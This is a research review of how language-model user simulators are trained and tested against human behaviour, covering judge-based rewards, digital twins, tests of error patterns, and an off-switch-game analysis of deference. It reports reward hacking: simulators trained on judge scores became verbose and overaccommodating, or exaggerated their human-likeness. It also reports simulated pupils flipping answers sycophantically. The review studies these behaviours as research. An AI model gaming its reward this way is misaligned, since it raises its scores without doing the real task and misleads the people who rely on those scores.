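*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily a trained judge can detect simulated users. They collected 4,146 clothes-shopping conversations from 897 paid participants. About a fifth of the tasks went to a deliberately bad assistant that misread keywords and had a worse search tool. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn.

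The researchers compared three simulators: a prompted one, one that saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the data. The last two matched people better on most statistics, such as message length. But a classifier trained to separate human from simulated conversations was right 99% of the time, and gave all three simulators an average probability of 0.004 of being human. A classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 92% of the time. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026), Google's shorter account of the study, lists flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking as giveaways.

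In a more useful test, the researchers gave two simulators only conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one. Like real shoppers, both became more frustrated and accepted fewer recommendations, while the prompted simulator stayed unusually patient. The first two had therefore learned something about how people react, not just a fixed style. However, a language model judged the frustration, and its ratings of real conversations correlated only weakly with participants' own reports (0.17). Human observers did no better (0.12).

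Meshi and colleagues used their classifier only to measure realism. A judge's score can also serve as the training signal in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The risk is that the model learns to raise its score without becoming more realistic. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) found that models trained this way became verbose and overaccommodating. Their scores rose, but they gave much lower probabilities to what people had actually said. Models did better on that measure when they were trained to reason in a way that made the real replies more likely.

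Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, tried to prevent this by having the judge compare each generated message with the real one. They used PRISM and Reddit discussions, and gave the model examples of each person's earlier messages and a summary of that person's traits. After some fine-tuning, the model, Qwen3-8B, wrote four candidate messages at a time. A larger model scored each from 1 (the real message is clearly the person's) to 7 (the generated one is). If the score is $s$, the reward is

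$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

The cap at 5 removes any benefit from seeming far more human than the person, which the researchers had seen happen in early experiments.

They then asked 360 people to read someone's earlier messages and pick which of two new messages that person had written. On PRISM, people picked the generated message 57% of the time after this training, compared with 49% after fine-tuning alone. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 41%.

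A perfect imitation would win 50% of the time, although Wang and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better. By the 50% standard, the fine-tuned model was already about right on PRISM, and reinforcement learning made it slightly too convincing. This may be because a score of 4 means that the judge can't tell the messages apart, but a score of 5 earns a higher reward, so the model gains by exaggerating whatever seems typical of the person. The Reddit result is a clearer improvement, although people found those comparisons harder to judge.

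### Learning from written criticism

A score tells the model how well it did but not what to change. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, added written criticism. Their model, DITTO, started from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on 1,024 examples from each of ten tasks, including playing users, characters from novels and students. Each training step works as follows:

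1. The model writes an answer.
2. GPT-5-nano scores it and explains what was wrong. It told one simulated seller, for example, that repetitive and lecture-like lines made the seller less believable.
3. The model reads the criticism and writes a second answer, which also gets a score.
4. Training makes whichever answers scored above the group's average more likely, including when the model hasn't seen any criticism.

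DITTO's average score over the ten tasks was 0.726, compared with 0.533 before training and 0.678 after ordinary reinforcement learning with scores alone. On a task based on the tests in *Flipping the Dialogue*, it scored 0.930 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.575. But the researchers had built training examples for the same qualities this task measures, such as staying in the user's role. GPT-5-nano judged most of the tasks that needed a judge, so the scores don't show whether people would find DITTO realistic.

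One of the ten tasks, Mistakes, requires the model to make systematic errors. The model receives a multiple-choice maths question and a description of a misconception, and has to pick the wrong answer that a student with that misconception would choose. For instance, a student who ignores the decimal point would say that 0.35 is larger than 0.4. The training examples come from Eedi, a set of school maths questions with labels linking wrong answers to misconceptions.

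The model got 46% of these questions right before training, 58% after training with scores alone and 56% with criticism added. GPT-5.4 got 57% without this training. The test had only about 100 questions, so the last three figures are indistinguishable. Adding criticism therefore had no detectable benefit on the task closest to human error. This makes sense, because the task has one correct response and a score is enough to show whether the model found it.

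Even a perfect result would leave much of the problem unsolved, because the prompt states the misconception and the model only has to work out its consequences. A simulated student would also need to have the misconceptions that real students have, and apply them about as often. Sun and colleagues didn't test either.

### Training assistants against different simulators

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged simulators by whether they help produce a better assistant. They used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different simulated users, keeping the scoring rules and judges the same. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a role-playing prompt, and another was the same model fine-tuned on the human turns in WildChat.

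Next, 283 people each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with two anonymous assistants side by side, picking the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator beat the starting assistant 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the starting assistant 58.1% of the time and the role-play-trained one 57.3%.

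The researchers tested more simulators on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. Language models check each assistant's final reply against a list of requirements. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the starting assistant.

| Simulator used in training | WildBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, with a real opening message | 59.9% | – |
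| The same, with personas | 61.3% | – |
| The same, with personas and a newer 32B model | 63.3% | – |
| Fine-tuned, 7B | 67.9% | – |
| Fine-tuned, 14B | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Fine-tuned, 32B | 75.0% | – |

The personas included impatient users, careless typists and users who wandered off topic. Suh and colleagues say that persona conditioning improved the assistant, but most of the gain came from the real opening message. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained with only the real opening, which is within the margin of error. Using a larger role-playing model also made no significant difference, but the largest fine-tuned model produced a clearly better assistant than the two smaller fine-tuned models did.

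Some of the fine-tuned simulator's advantage in the human study may come from its opening messages. It started from real ones during the assistant's training, while the role-playing simulator in that study wrote its own. The WildBench results suggest that the later messages matter too, because the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with role-playing and real openings 60.0% of the time. However, WildBench comes from WildChat, the source of the fine-tuning data, so this comparison favours the fine-tuned simulator.

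The role-playing prompt already included an instruction to make occasional mistakes, such as misspelling words, giving wrong dates and asking unclear questions, but this wasn't enough to produce an assistant that people preferred. The experiment doesn't show that learned errors caused the fine-tuned simulator's advantage, because the two simulators also differed in tone, message length and what they asked for. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's largest advantages over the role-playing one were in creative writing, role-play and editing, and there was no significant difference in maths or coding. The study therefore provides little evidence about decisions like Mei Davis's, where the user can pick the wrong option.

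### Why specialised models did badly on τ-bench

Specialised models scored lower than many prompted ones on the User-Sim Index, which compares simulated customers with people on the τ-bench tasks. Zhou and colleagues report scores of 67.2 for CoSER-8B, 62.0 for UserLM-8B, 59.8 for HumanLike-7B and 46.9 for HumanLM-opinion, compared with 76.0 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Small size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary prompted model, scored 69.5 and is no larger than any of these models whose names state their size. The type of instruction probably matters more. UserLM learned from brief summaries of open-ended chats, whereas a τ-bench prompt contains names, order details and rules for choosing between requests. UserLM also started from a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Suh and colleagues expect their own WildChat-trained simulator to struggle with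 τ-bench for similar reasons.

The scores fit this explanation. UserLM is 14 points behind DeepSeek-V3.1, and 6 of those points come from how it gives out information. It included 4.8 names, numbers and similar identifiers in each message, while people included 2.6. When Naous and colleagues tested it with only a vague goal, it rarely copied the summary. They had also found in early experiments that a user model given a fully detailed goal repeats it.

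UserLM also sometimes confused its role, opening a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It scored 94% on a test of staying in the user's role, but that test checked only whether the model answered its own quiz question when the assistant asked for help, and didn't involve customer service.

The studies also use different standards of realism. UserLM is trained to write what chatbot users are likely to type. The User-Sim Index gives higher scores to simulators that behave like participants following a script, and it also counts survey ratings, which UserLM was never trained to give. UserLM scored 80.0 on reactions to errors, higher than GPT-4o's 72.4. A simulator can therefore be useful for training a writing assistant but unsuitable for testing a refund policy.

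The low scores don't show that training on human behaviour fails in customer service, because none of the four models had been trained on comparable human conversations. Zhou and colleagues reserved the ones they collected for testing. The purpose-trained simulators in *OdysSim* have since scored higher on the index.

### Varied populations and stable individuals

Suppose half of all travellers always want an aisle seat and half always want a window seat. A model trained on everyone's conversations, without labels showing who wrote each one, will learn to ask for each seat half the time. If a researcher runs it for 1,000 travellers, the split will be right. But if the same simulated traveller books again the next day, the model starts from an empty conversation and chooses at random again. Its two answers will agree 50% of the time, while a real traveller's would always agree.

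Error rates have the same problem. If half the users in a population err on 5% of choices and the other half on 35%, a perfectly trained model errs on 20% of first choices. When its first choice is visibly a mistake, the chance that it is imitating someone from the careless half is 87.5%, so its chance of another mistake in that conversation should rise to about 31%. In a new conversation, real users who made that first mistake would still err about 31% of the time on average, but the model would go back to 20%.

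UserLM shows this kind of variety. When it pursued the same goal ten times, its shortest conversation averaged 2.1 messages and its longest 6.7, compared with 4.0 and 5.4 for GPT-4o. Its wording also varied much more. This variety helps test whether an assistant can handle many different people, but it would mislead a researcher who treats the ten runs as one person on ten occasions. Naous and colleagues describe UserLM as a simulator of a broad audience and leave personalised versions to future work.

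Giving the model a person's earlier messages, as Wang and colleagues did, should help. But their judges compared one message at a time, so the model could sound like the right person even if its preferences, such as which seat it wants, changed from one day to the next. Testing for stable habits would require asking real people and their simulated counterparts the same questions on several occasions, and ordinary chat logs rarely contain repeated questions like these.

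### Changing one error at a time

A researcher using an error rule can double Davis's error rate without changing her manner, memory or preferences. A fine-tuned model has no equivalent setting, because the same training shaped all of its behaviour. Meshi and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on realism reduces control.

The usual remedy is to label the training conversations afterwards. For example, a language model might mark each conversation in which the customer chose the worse refund, and the simulator then learns to behave differently when given that label. But customers who chose badly may also have been more hurried, written shorter messages or had more complicated orders, so a simulator given the label may reproduce these differences along with the error.

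Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllable User Simulation* that the label also depends on what the assistant did. In their example, a shop's customers buy one item 80% of the time when the assistant recommends it, and a second item 20% of the time. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. A simulator trained on those conversations with the labels "buys" and "doesn't buy" learns to use each label half the time. A new assistant that always recommends the better item should make a sale 80% of the time, but in the simulation it still makes one only half the time, because the label settles the outcome before the assistant says anything.

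The same could happen with errors. If customers chose the wrong refund because the old assistant explained the options badly, a simulator told to play a customer who chooses wrongly would do so even with a clear explanation. The researcher would then conclude that explaining the options clearly doesn't help.

Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using only traits that were fixed before the conversation, or updating the user's state at each turn from what has happened so far. A designer can also combine the two, for example by having a customer start calm but with low patience and a rule for how unhelpful replies increase frustration, so that a good assistant can prevent an outburst. In tests on two sets of conversations, labels based on the whole conversation distorted the simulated users' behaviour and reduced its variety, while the recommended methods avoided this bias.

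These methods stop the label from predetermining the outcome, but they don't separate traits that occur together in the data. If impatient customers also tend to misread prices, a simulator trained on their conversations will probably show both traits. A designer who needs to vary only the misreading could produce it with an error rule and use the trained model just for the wording. However, a model like UserLM may not express the choice it is given, and none of these studies tested an error rule combined with a trained model.

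## Testing whether the errors have a human pattern

A designer can make a simulated user err through a rule, a persona, a memory limit or training. With any of these methods, the only way to find out whether the errors resemble human ones is to compare them with errors people make. Human-likeness scores based on wording can't replace that comparison, because they don't record which choices were wrong.

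The table lists seven tests, from least to most strict. The last column gives a fake, which is a trick that passes the test without making the simulated user much like a person. Each fake fails the test in the next row, so passing one test is never enough.

| Test | What to collect from people | Fake that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Choices with a known better option | Wrong answers inserted at random |
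| Spread between people | Many such choices from each person | Random wrong answers, at a different rate for each user |
| Questions wrong | Many people's choices on the same questions | A list of each question's error rate |
| Wrong answers given | Choices with at least three options | A list of how often people pick each option |
| Retest agreement | The same questions, asked twice | Stored answers, with some changed at random |
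| Clustering in time | Long series of choices, in order | A preference that drifts slowly |
| Response to correction | Replies to relevant and irrelevant feedback | A rule that gives in when it finds a keyword |

Each test also needs a ceiling, because people don't match one another perfectly. To find it, the designer splits the people into two random halves and compares them using the same measure. A simulated group the same size as one half can't be expected to match real people better than the halves match each other. When a test tracks individuals, the ceiling is how well a person's second answer matches their first.

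### The same error rate

This test compares how often people and simulated users pick the worse option. The margin of error should come from resampling people rather than individual answers, because 20 answers from one careless person aren't 20 independent observations.

Models often fail even this test. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) studied digital twins, which are language models given a real person's earlier answers and asked to respond to new questions as that person would. In 16 experiments on biases in judgement, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of the effects found in people, depending on the model. In one task, the best strategy is always to bet on the likelier outcome. All six models did this, compared with 30% of people. In a vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, while five of the models refused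 it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

A matching rate is easy to fake, however, as Balog and Bakken's random changes to their simulated pupils' answers showed.

### The same spread between people

To compare how much error rates differ between people, the designer calculates a rate for each person and then the variance of those rates. Part of the variance comes from chance, because nobody answers enough questions to reveal their true rate. If $p$ is a person's true error rate and each person makes $n$ choices, then

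$$\text{observed variance} = \text{variance of } p + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{n}$$

If users all have a true error rate of 20% and make 20 choices each, their observed error rates will have a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points from chance alone. If half have a true rate of 5% and half 35%, the standard deviation is about 17 points. The simulated users must answer as many questions as the people did, or the spread due to chance will differ.

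Models' answers usually vary too little. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 500 digital twins with 400 Philadelphia jurors on ten statements about distrust of the health care system. The twins' answers varied less on all ten. On whether medical records stay private, the standard deviation on a five-point scale was 0.32 for the twins and 1.18 for the jurors. The jurors took part in a much older study and weren't the people the twins represented, so differences in average distrust may reflect real changes in opinion. But such changes seem unlikely to explain a standard deviation nearly three-quarters smaller.

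Getting the spread right doesn't require simulating people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer 68 survey questions as real Lithuanian employees. They scored the answers on six aspects, including their distribution and the relationships between questions. The best model scored 0.81, and the employees' own answers scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that records how common each answer is and which answers go together, scored 0.82. The copula can generate a plausible set of respondents, but it can't answer a new question or hold a conversation.

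### The same questions wrong

For the third test, the designer calculates the error rate on each question for people and for simulated users, and correlates the two lists. The designer should do this separately for each question format, because combining formats can make random guessing look realistic, as it did with the Norwegian reading tests. Two halves of the real pupils in that study correlated at 0.895, so a simulator that reached 0.6 would be about two-thirds of the way to that ceiling.

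A simulator could pass this test by reproducing a stored list of human error rates. The designer can rule this out by using some questions to build the simulator and others to test it.

A designer can't get a good list just by asking a model how hard each question is. Acquaye and colleagues asked their ten models what percentage of pupils would answer each mathematics question correctly, and the correlations between these estimates and real results were all between −0.14 and 0.14. When the models instead answered the questions as many different pupils, combining the three best gave correlations of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades.

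### The right people wrong on the right questions

A simulator can have the right error rate on every question while assigning the errors to the wrong people. This matters whenever a simulated user represents a particular person. The best evidence on this problem comes from digital twins.

In early results, digital twins built from people's answers to over 500 questions predicted their other answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy achieved by using people's own earlier answers to predict their later ones. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) then tested the same kind of twins on 164 outcomes from 19 new studies. It measured accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the real person's, as a share of the scale.

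| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Giving the model a person's 500 answers raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points over telling it nothing about that person. Accuracy reported as a percentage of the human ceiling can therefore be misleading unless the designer also reports the scores for random answers and for a model that has no information about the person.

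Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, looked at 12 experiments that each compare two groups, for example people who read about the same choice as a gain or as a loss. A twin can reproduce the average difference between the groups without predicting who in each group will answer unusually. To test for the second ability, they subtracted the group average from every answer and correlated what remained. If $Y$ is the person's answer, $\hat{Y}$ the twin's and $T$ the group, the measure is

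$$\rho_T = \text{Corr}\big(Y - E[Y \mid T],\ \hat{Y} - E[\hat{Y} \mid T]\big)$$

The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Effect in people | Effect in twins | $\rho_T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing as gain or loss | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Selling price against buying price | 1.68 | 1.35 | 0.072 |
| Anchoring on an irrelevant number | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Judging by proportions | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

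The twins' average effect went in the human direction in seven of the 12 experiments, and in the first two rows it was also about the right size. But the median $\rho_T$ was only 0.028. In the framing experiment, the twins' answers contained almost no information about who would answer differently, so a researcher could shuffle them among the people in each group and lose almost nothing. In the experiment on judging by proportions, the twins' answers contained some information about who would respond more strongly, but their average effect went in the wrong direction.

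The ceiling on $\rho_T$ is below 1 because people answer inconsistently. If two answers from the same person correlate at 0.5, no prediction can correlate with either answer above $\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.71. The twins score far below any plausible ceiling.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the experiments had no obvious connection with the information the twins had about each person. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where a person's party is clearly relevant. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average correlation of 0.222, compared with 0.190 for GPT-4.1-mini. A newer Qwen model matched the average results better than its predecessor did, but it matched individuals slightly worse.

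Correcting the spread of the twins' answers afterwards doesn't make each twin more like the person it copies. When Zhang and Ma adjusted twins' answers to a personality questionnaire to match the distribution of people's answers, the correlation with the real individuals consistently fell. Errors drawn from a realistic distribution are good enough to simulate a crowd, but a designer who needs a copy of one customer should measure that customer's errors directly.

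### The same wrong answer

Two pupils can get the same question wrong for different reasons. If a question has at least three options, the designer can check whether people and simulated users choose the same wrong answer. The simplest measure is the share of questions on which the most common wrong answer is the same in both groups.

Acquaye and colleagues found a match on about 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. They put chance at 25% for questions with four options and 20% for those with five, but those levels count the correct option as a possible match. A four-option question has only three wrong answers, so two groups with unrelated errors would have the same most common wrong answer about a third of the time, or a quarter of the time with five options. The weakest models may therefore have done no better than chance on many questions. Matches were most common in measurement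 and least common in algebra, where pupils can go wrong in more ways.

Even two groups of real pupils wouldn't always have the same most common wrong answer, since on some questions two wrong answers are almost equally popular. Acquaye and colleagues had only national totals, so they couldn't split the pupils into groups to measure how often this happens. Comparing the percentages for each wrong option would avoid the problem, because a question on which pupils divide 21% to 20% would no longer count as a complete match or mismatch.

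*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) made such a comparison and found moderate correlations between the probabilities that models give to wrong answers and how often students choose them. Smaller models made more mistakes than larger ones, but their probabilities matched the students' choices about as well as the larger models' did, so the extra mistakes didn't make them more realistic.

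This test adds nothing for a customer like Mei Davis, who has only two options. It becomes useful if she can also keep both items, ask for store credit or give up.

### The same answer when asked again

People and simulated users should answer the same questions twice, with the same number of other questions in between. How often the two answers agree depends on how close the options are, so the 77% agreement that Jenke and King found in surveys isn't a target for every task.

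With two options, the designer can combine retest agreement with the error rate to find out how many errors recur. If $e$ is the error rate, the same on both occasions, and $a$ is the agreement, then the share of first-time errors that the user makes again is

$$1 - \frac{1-a}{2e}$$

Suppose people err on 20% of choices and give the same answer 77% of the time when asked again. This means they repeat about 43% of their errors. If errors were independent and equally likely on every choice, people would repeat only 20% of them, and their answers would match 68% of the time. The extra repetition could come from a few hard questions, a few careless people or lasting misunderstandings. Calculating the repetition rate for each question and each person helps to distinguish these causes.

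The simulated user should also have the same information that people had. A model can copy its first answer if that answer is still in the conversation, but it has no record of the answer in a new conversation.

High agreement on a questionnaire doesn't guarantee stable behaviour. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that when models with the same persona described themselves in separate conversations, their scores had standard deviations of only 1.5 to 4.5 on a 36-point scale. Their self-descriptions also stayed stable within a conversation, but other models that rated the transcripts gave ratings that showed the persona fading. Some of that fading may come from how the raters handled longer transcripts. Even so, a retest should repeat the kind of choice that matters in the experiment, not only ask simulated users to describe themselves.

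### The same clustering in time

A designer can test whether a simulated user's answers drift apart over time as people's do by plotting, for both groups, how often repeated answers agree against the number of choices made between them. A simulated user with the slowly drifting preference described earlier would pass, but that preference doesn't depend on what has just happened to the user. A stricter version checks how people choose after particular events.

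Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, ran this stricter test with 110 people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each chose between the same two options 100 times. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky one gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, so it was slightly worse on average. The people and models started without these odds, but after each choice they saw what both options would have given.

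People chose the risky option 71% of the time, and Gemini, with the full history repeated in every prompt, chose it 74% of the time. Their error rates were nearly identical, but they reacted very differently to a loss. The table shows how often people took the risky option next.

| Previous round | Risky option paid 1 | Risky option lost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Person took the risky option | 78% | 67% |
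| Person took the safe option | 48% | 58% |

After a big loss, people were more likely to switch options, whichever one they had chosen. Even those who had just avoided the loss became more willing to take the risk. People were most likely to take the risky option three rounds after a loss, and became warier again much later. Plonsky and others had earlier explained this as people trying to find patterns in random events.

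The models showed neither effect. Nearly all of them avoided the risky option right after a loss, but one round later the loss had almost no effect on their choices. In this task, Gemini's choices matched a rule of picking whatever paid best in the last round 81% of the time, and people's choices matched it 67% of the time. Someone who ignored the last round and took the risky option 71% of the time would also match the rule 67% of the time. Ignoring the last round and choosing at Gemini's overall rate would give a 69% match, so the last round clearly affected Gemini's choices. Changing the temperature made very little difference.

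An assistant trained with this simulated user would learn that a bad outcome matters for only one round. It might then wrongly treat a real customer's complaint as forgotten.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three other tasks. In one task, players drew cards from four decks and had to discover which two paid best in the long run. All five models outscored people. By the last ten rounds, people and models mostly chose the two good decks, but people drew from both about equally while each model favoured one. In a betting task, people bet more as their odds improved, but o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before they answer, bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds.

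A program that used the percentages in the table above could reproduce people's immediate reactions to a loss. It would still miss the slower changes over the following rounds, so the comparison should cover at least 15 or 20 rounds after each event.

### The same response to correction

The last test is the most relevant to an assistant that talks to its users, because it measures what leads a user to correct a mistake. Someone who picks the wrong refund because they misread a price should change their mind when the assistant points out the price. They should be less likely to change it if the assistant explains something irrelevant or only asks whether they are sure.

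Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this with simulated pupils. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column will calculate 182 − 125 as 63 instead of 57. Each model learned from its prompt that it was a student who had given a particular wrong answer, and then received one of three kinds of feedback:

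- **Targeted:** addresses the misconception behind the wrong answer.
- **Misaligned:** addresses a different misconception from the same area of mathematics.
- **Generic:** says only that the answer is wrong.

If $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the shares of pupils who switch to the correct answer after each kind, the Selective Flip Score is

$$\text{SFS} = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

A score of 1 means that only targeted feedback works, and 0 means that targeted feedback works no better than the other two kinds on average. The table shows results for five of the seven models on a set of arithmetic problems.

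| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on this set or on a second set made from real multiple-choice questions. Prompting the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant barely helped. Models that were better at finding the right answer after generic feedback tended to score lower, which suggests that the models simply solved the problem again whenever someone told them they were wrong.

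The prompt didn't state the misconception, so Do and colleagues checked whether the models had worked it out. They had the models explain their wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several models, especially the stronger ones, gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, but still abandoned it after irrelevant feedback. When models switched answers, they rarely just agreed. They usually gave plausible reasoning that mentioned the feedback, so a reader who saw only one conversation would probably think the lesson had worked.

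Fine-tuning on replies written by GPT-4o-mini improved the scores. In these replies, a pupil corrects the mistake after targeted feedback and otherwise keeps the wrong answer, objects or gets confused. Qwen3-4B gained 0.56 on the arithmetic problems and 0.25 on the multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.45 and 0.09. Reinforcement learning that rewarded selective switching generally added a little more, and much of the improvement carried over from one set of problems to the other.

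However, the study included no real pupils, so nobody knows the human score. It is unlikely to be 1, because a pupil who made a slip may find it as soon as a teacher says the answer is wrong, and one with a deep misconception may not understand even a good explanation. A simulator trained towards a score of 1 could therefore become more stubborn than people. A model wrote the feedback, and some of the misaligned comments may have been useful by accident. To measure the human score, researchers would need to randomly assign pupils to the same three kinds of feedback and calculate the score separately for slips and misconceptions.

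For Davis, the targeted feedback would be that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. The misaligned feedback could explain how long delivery takes, and the generic feedback would be "are you sure?". A program could pass the test by storing the cause of her mistake and correcting it when the assistant mentions both amounts. The correction is fake if it depends on exact keywords, but this may be the best design available if the program can reliably check what the assistant has explained. The program, rather than the language model, still has to make her next choice, because the model can now see both amounts.

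### Whether a model's own inconsistency could replace a person's

Language models are inconsistent even without being designed to be, which would be convenient if their inconsistency resembled people's. Two studies from September 2026 show that it follows a pattern that only partly matches the human one.

Chawla and colleagues had seven models repeatedly choose between pairs of items from sets of 50. The sets contained jokes, moral dilemmas, cities and radioactive isotopes. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Almost every combination of model and task had more such circular preferences than a single ranking with random noise could produce. The circular preferences remained when the wording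 and the order of the options stayed the same.

A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking, as it would for the professor who picks the nearest meeting place. People's choices in the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture. The ranking with the most weight (59%) favored protecting vulnerable people, such as children and pregnant women. Another (26%) favored protecting people of high status, and a third had the remaining 15%. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking that resembled the largest human one, so it would leave out the other two. Gemma 3 12B had more than one ranking, but none matched either of the two main human ones.

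The human choices also came from a large public collection, so the three rankings may reflect different groups of people. A model that reproduced all three might then match the crowd without matching any single person.

On factual questions, the models' errors clustered on particular items. One ranking inferred from DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices placed Denver third by population among the 50 cities, and another placed it 41st. People also have gaps in their knowledge of cities, but there is no reason to expect Denver to be one of them. Errors that cluster this way could therefore still fail a test of whether models and people get the same questions wrong.

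Sun and colleagues tested whether shopping context affects models' choices as it does people's. In 140,000 trials, 12 models chose between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Every model chose the expensive product more often when the context suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase. The effect was largest when the model was otherwise undecided, which fits the human tendency to waver between close options.

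According to the theory behind the jam example, people do this because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. The researchers tested ten models in five kinds of context and found both changes in only 26% of the combinations, close to the 25% expected if each change had gone up or down at random. Larger models weren't reliably closer to the prediction, and reasoning before answering helped consistently only when the context explicitly told the model what to focus on. The 26% doesn't directly measure distance from human behaviour, because the predictions came from theory and earlier experiments rather than from people answering the same questions. But it shows that a simulated shopper could buy more expensive jam in a farm shop, as people do, and still react to a discount there in a way that people wouldn't.

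A 2024 study by Ryan Liu and colleagues suggested a simpler problem, that models are too rational. It compared several models with a large collection of human choices between gambles. Whether the models were simulating people or predicting their choices, they favored the option with the highest average payoff more than people did. Later work partly supports this. Peng and colleagues list excessive rationality among the five main distortions of digital twins, and in the card task, the models in Li and colleagues' study chose more consistently than people did.

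But models aren't always more rational than people. In the task where the risky option was slightly worse on average, people chose it 71% of the time, while Horowitz and Plonsky's models chose it 74% to 90% of the time. In Zhang and Ma's comparison of biases, the newest model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of the 16 human effects, more than any other model. A designer can't make a model behave like a person by adding a standard amount of noise, because on some tasks the model already makes more mistakes than people do.

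## What the user's errors do to an experiment on deference

The off-switch game models an AI system that can act, stop, or let a person decide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used it in *The Off-Switch Game* to study when a robot would let someone switch it off, but it fits any decision that an assistant could leave to its user.

Suppose an assistant could move a customer to a different phone plan. The new plan is worth $U$ dollars a month more to the customer than the current one, or less if $U$ is negative. The customer has what they need to work out $U$. The assistant doesn't, because $U$ depends on how the customer uses the phone. It has three options:

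- **Act:** switch the plan without asking, which is worth $E[U]$ on average.
- **Stop:** leave the plan alone, which is worth 0.
- **Defer:** propose the switch and let the customer approve or block it. If the customer approves with probability $\pi(U)$, this is worth $E[\pi(U)\,U]$.

The gain from deferring is the difference between its value and that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\,0)$$

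A perfect customer approves the switch whenever $U$ is positive and blocks it whenever $U$ is negative. Deferring to this customer never does worse than acting or stopping, and it does better whenever $U$ could be either positive or negative.

For a customer who makes mistakes, let $q(U)$ be the probability of the wrong answer. Let $U^+$ be the customer's gain if the switch is good and 0 otherwise, and $U^-$ the size of the loss if it is bad and 0 otherwise. The formula then becomes

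$$\Delta = \min\big(E[U^+],\,E[U^-]\big) - E\big[q(U)\,|U|\big]$$

The first term is what a perfect customer's decision would add. It is large only if the assistant is unsure whether the switch is good or bad. The second term is what the customer's mistakes cost, with each mistake weighted by the money at stake, so the error rate itself doesn't appear in the formula. Deferring is best when the first term is larger than the second.

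### Four customers with the same error rate

Suppose the new plan would cost the customer $2 or $0.50 more a month, or save them $1 or $4, and the assistant considers all four equally likely. Acting saves the customer an average of $0.625 a month, while deferring to a customer who makes no errors saves an average of $1.25.

Four customers could each get 25% of these decisions wrong in different ways. One makes Boltzmann choices with β = 0.7, and another makes uniform errors. The third overlooks the roaming fee that makes the plan $2 more expensive, and so always approves that switch. The fourth assumes that a $4 saving is a trick and always blocks the switch.

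| Customer | Approves −2 | Approves −0.5 | Approves +1 | Approves +4 | Cost of errors | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.25 |
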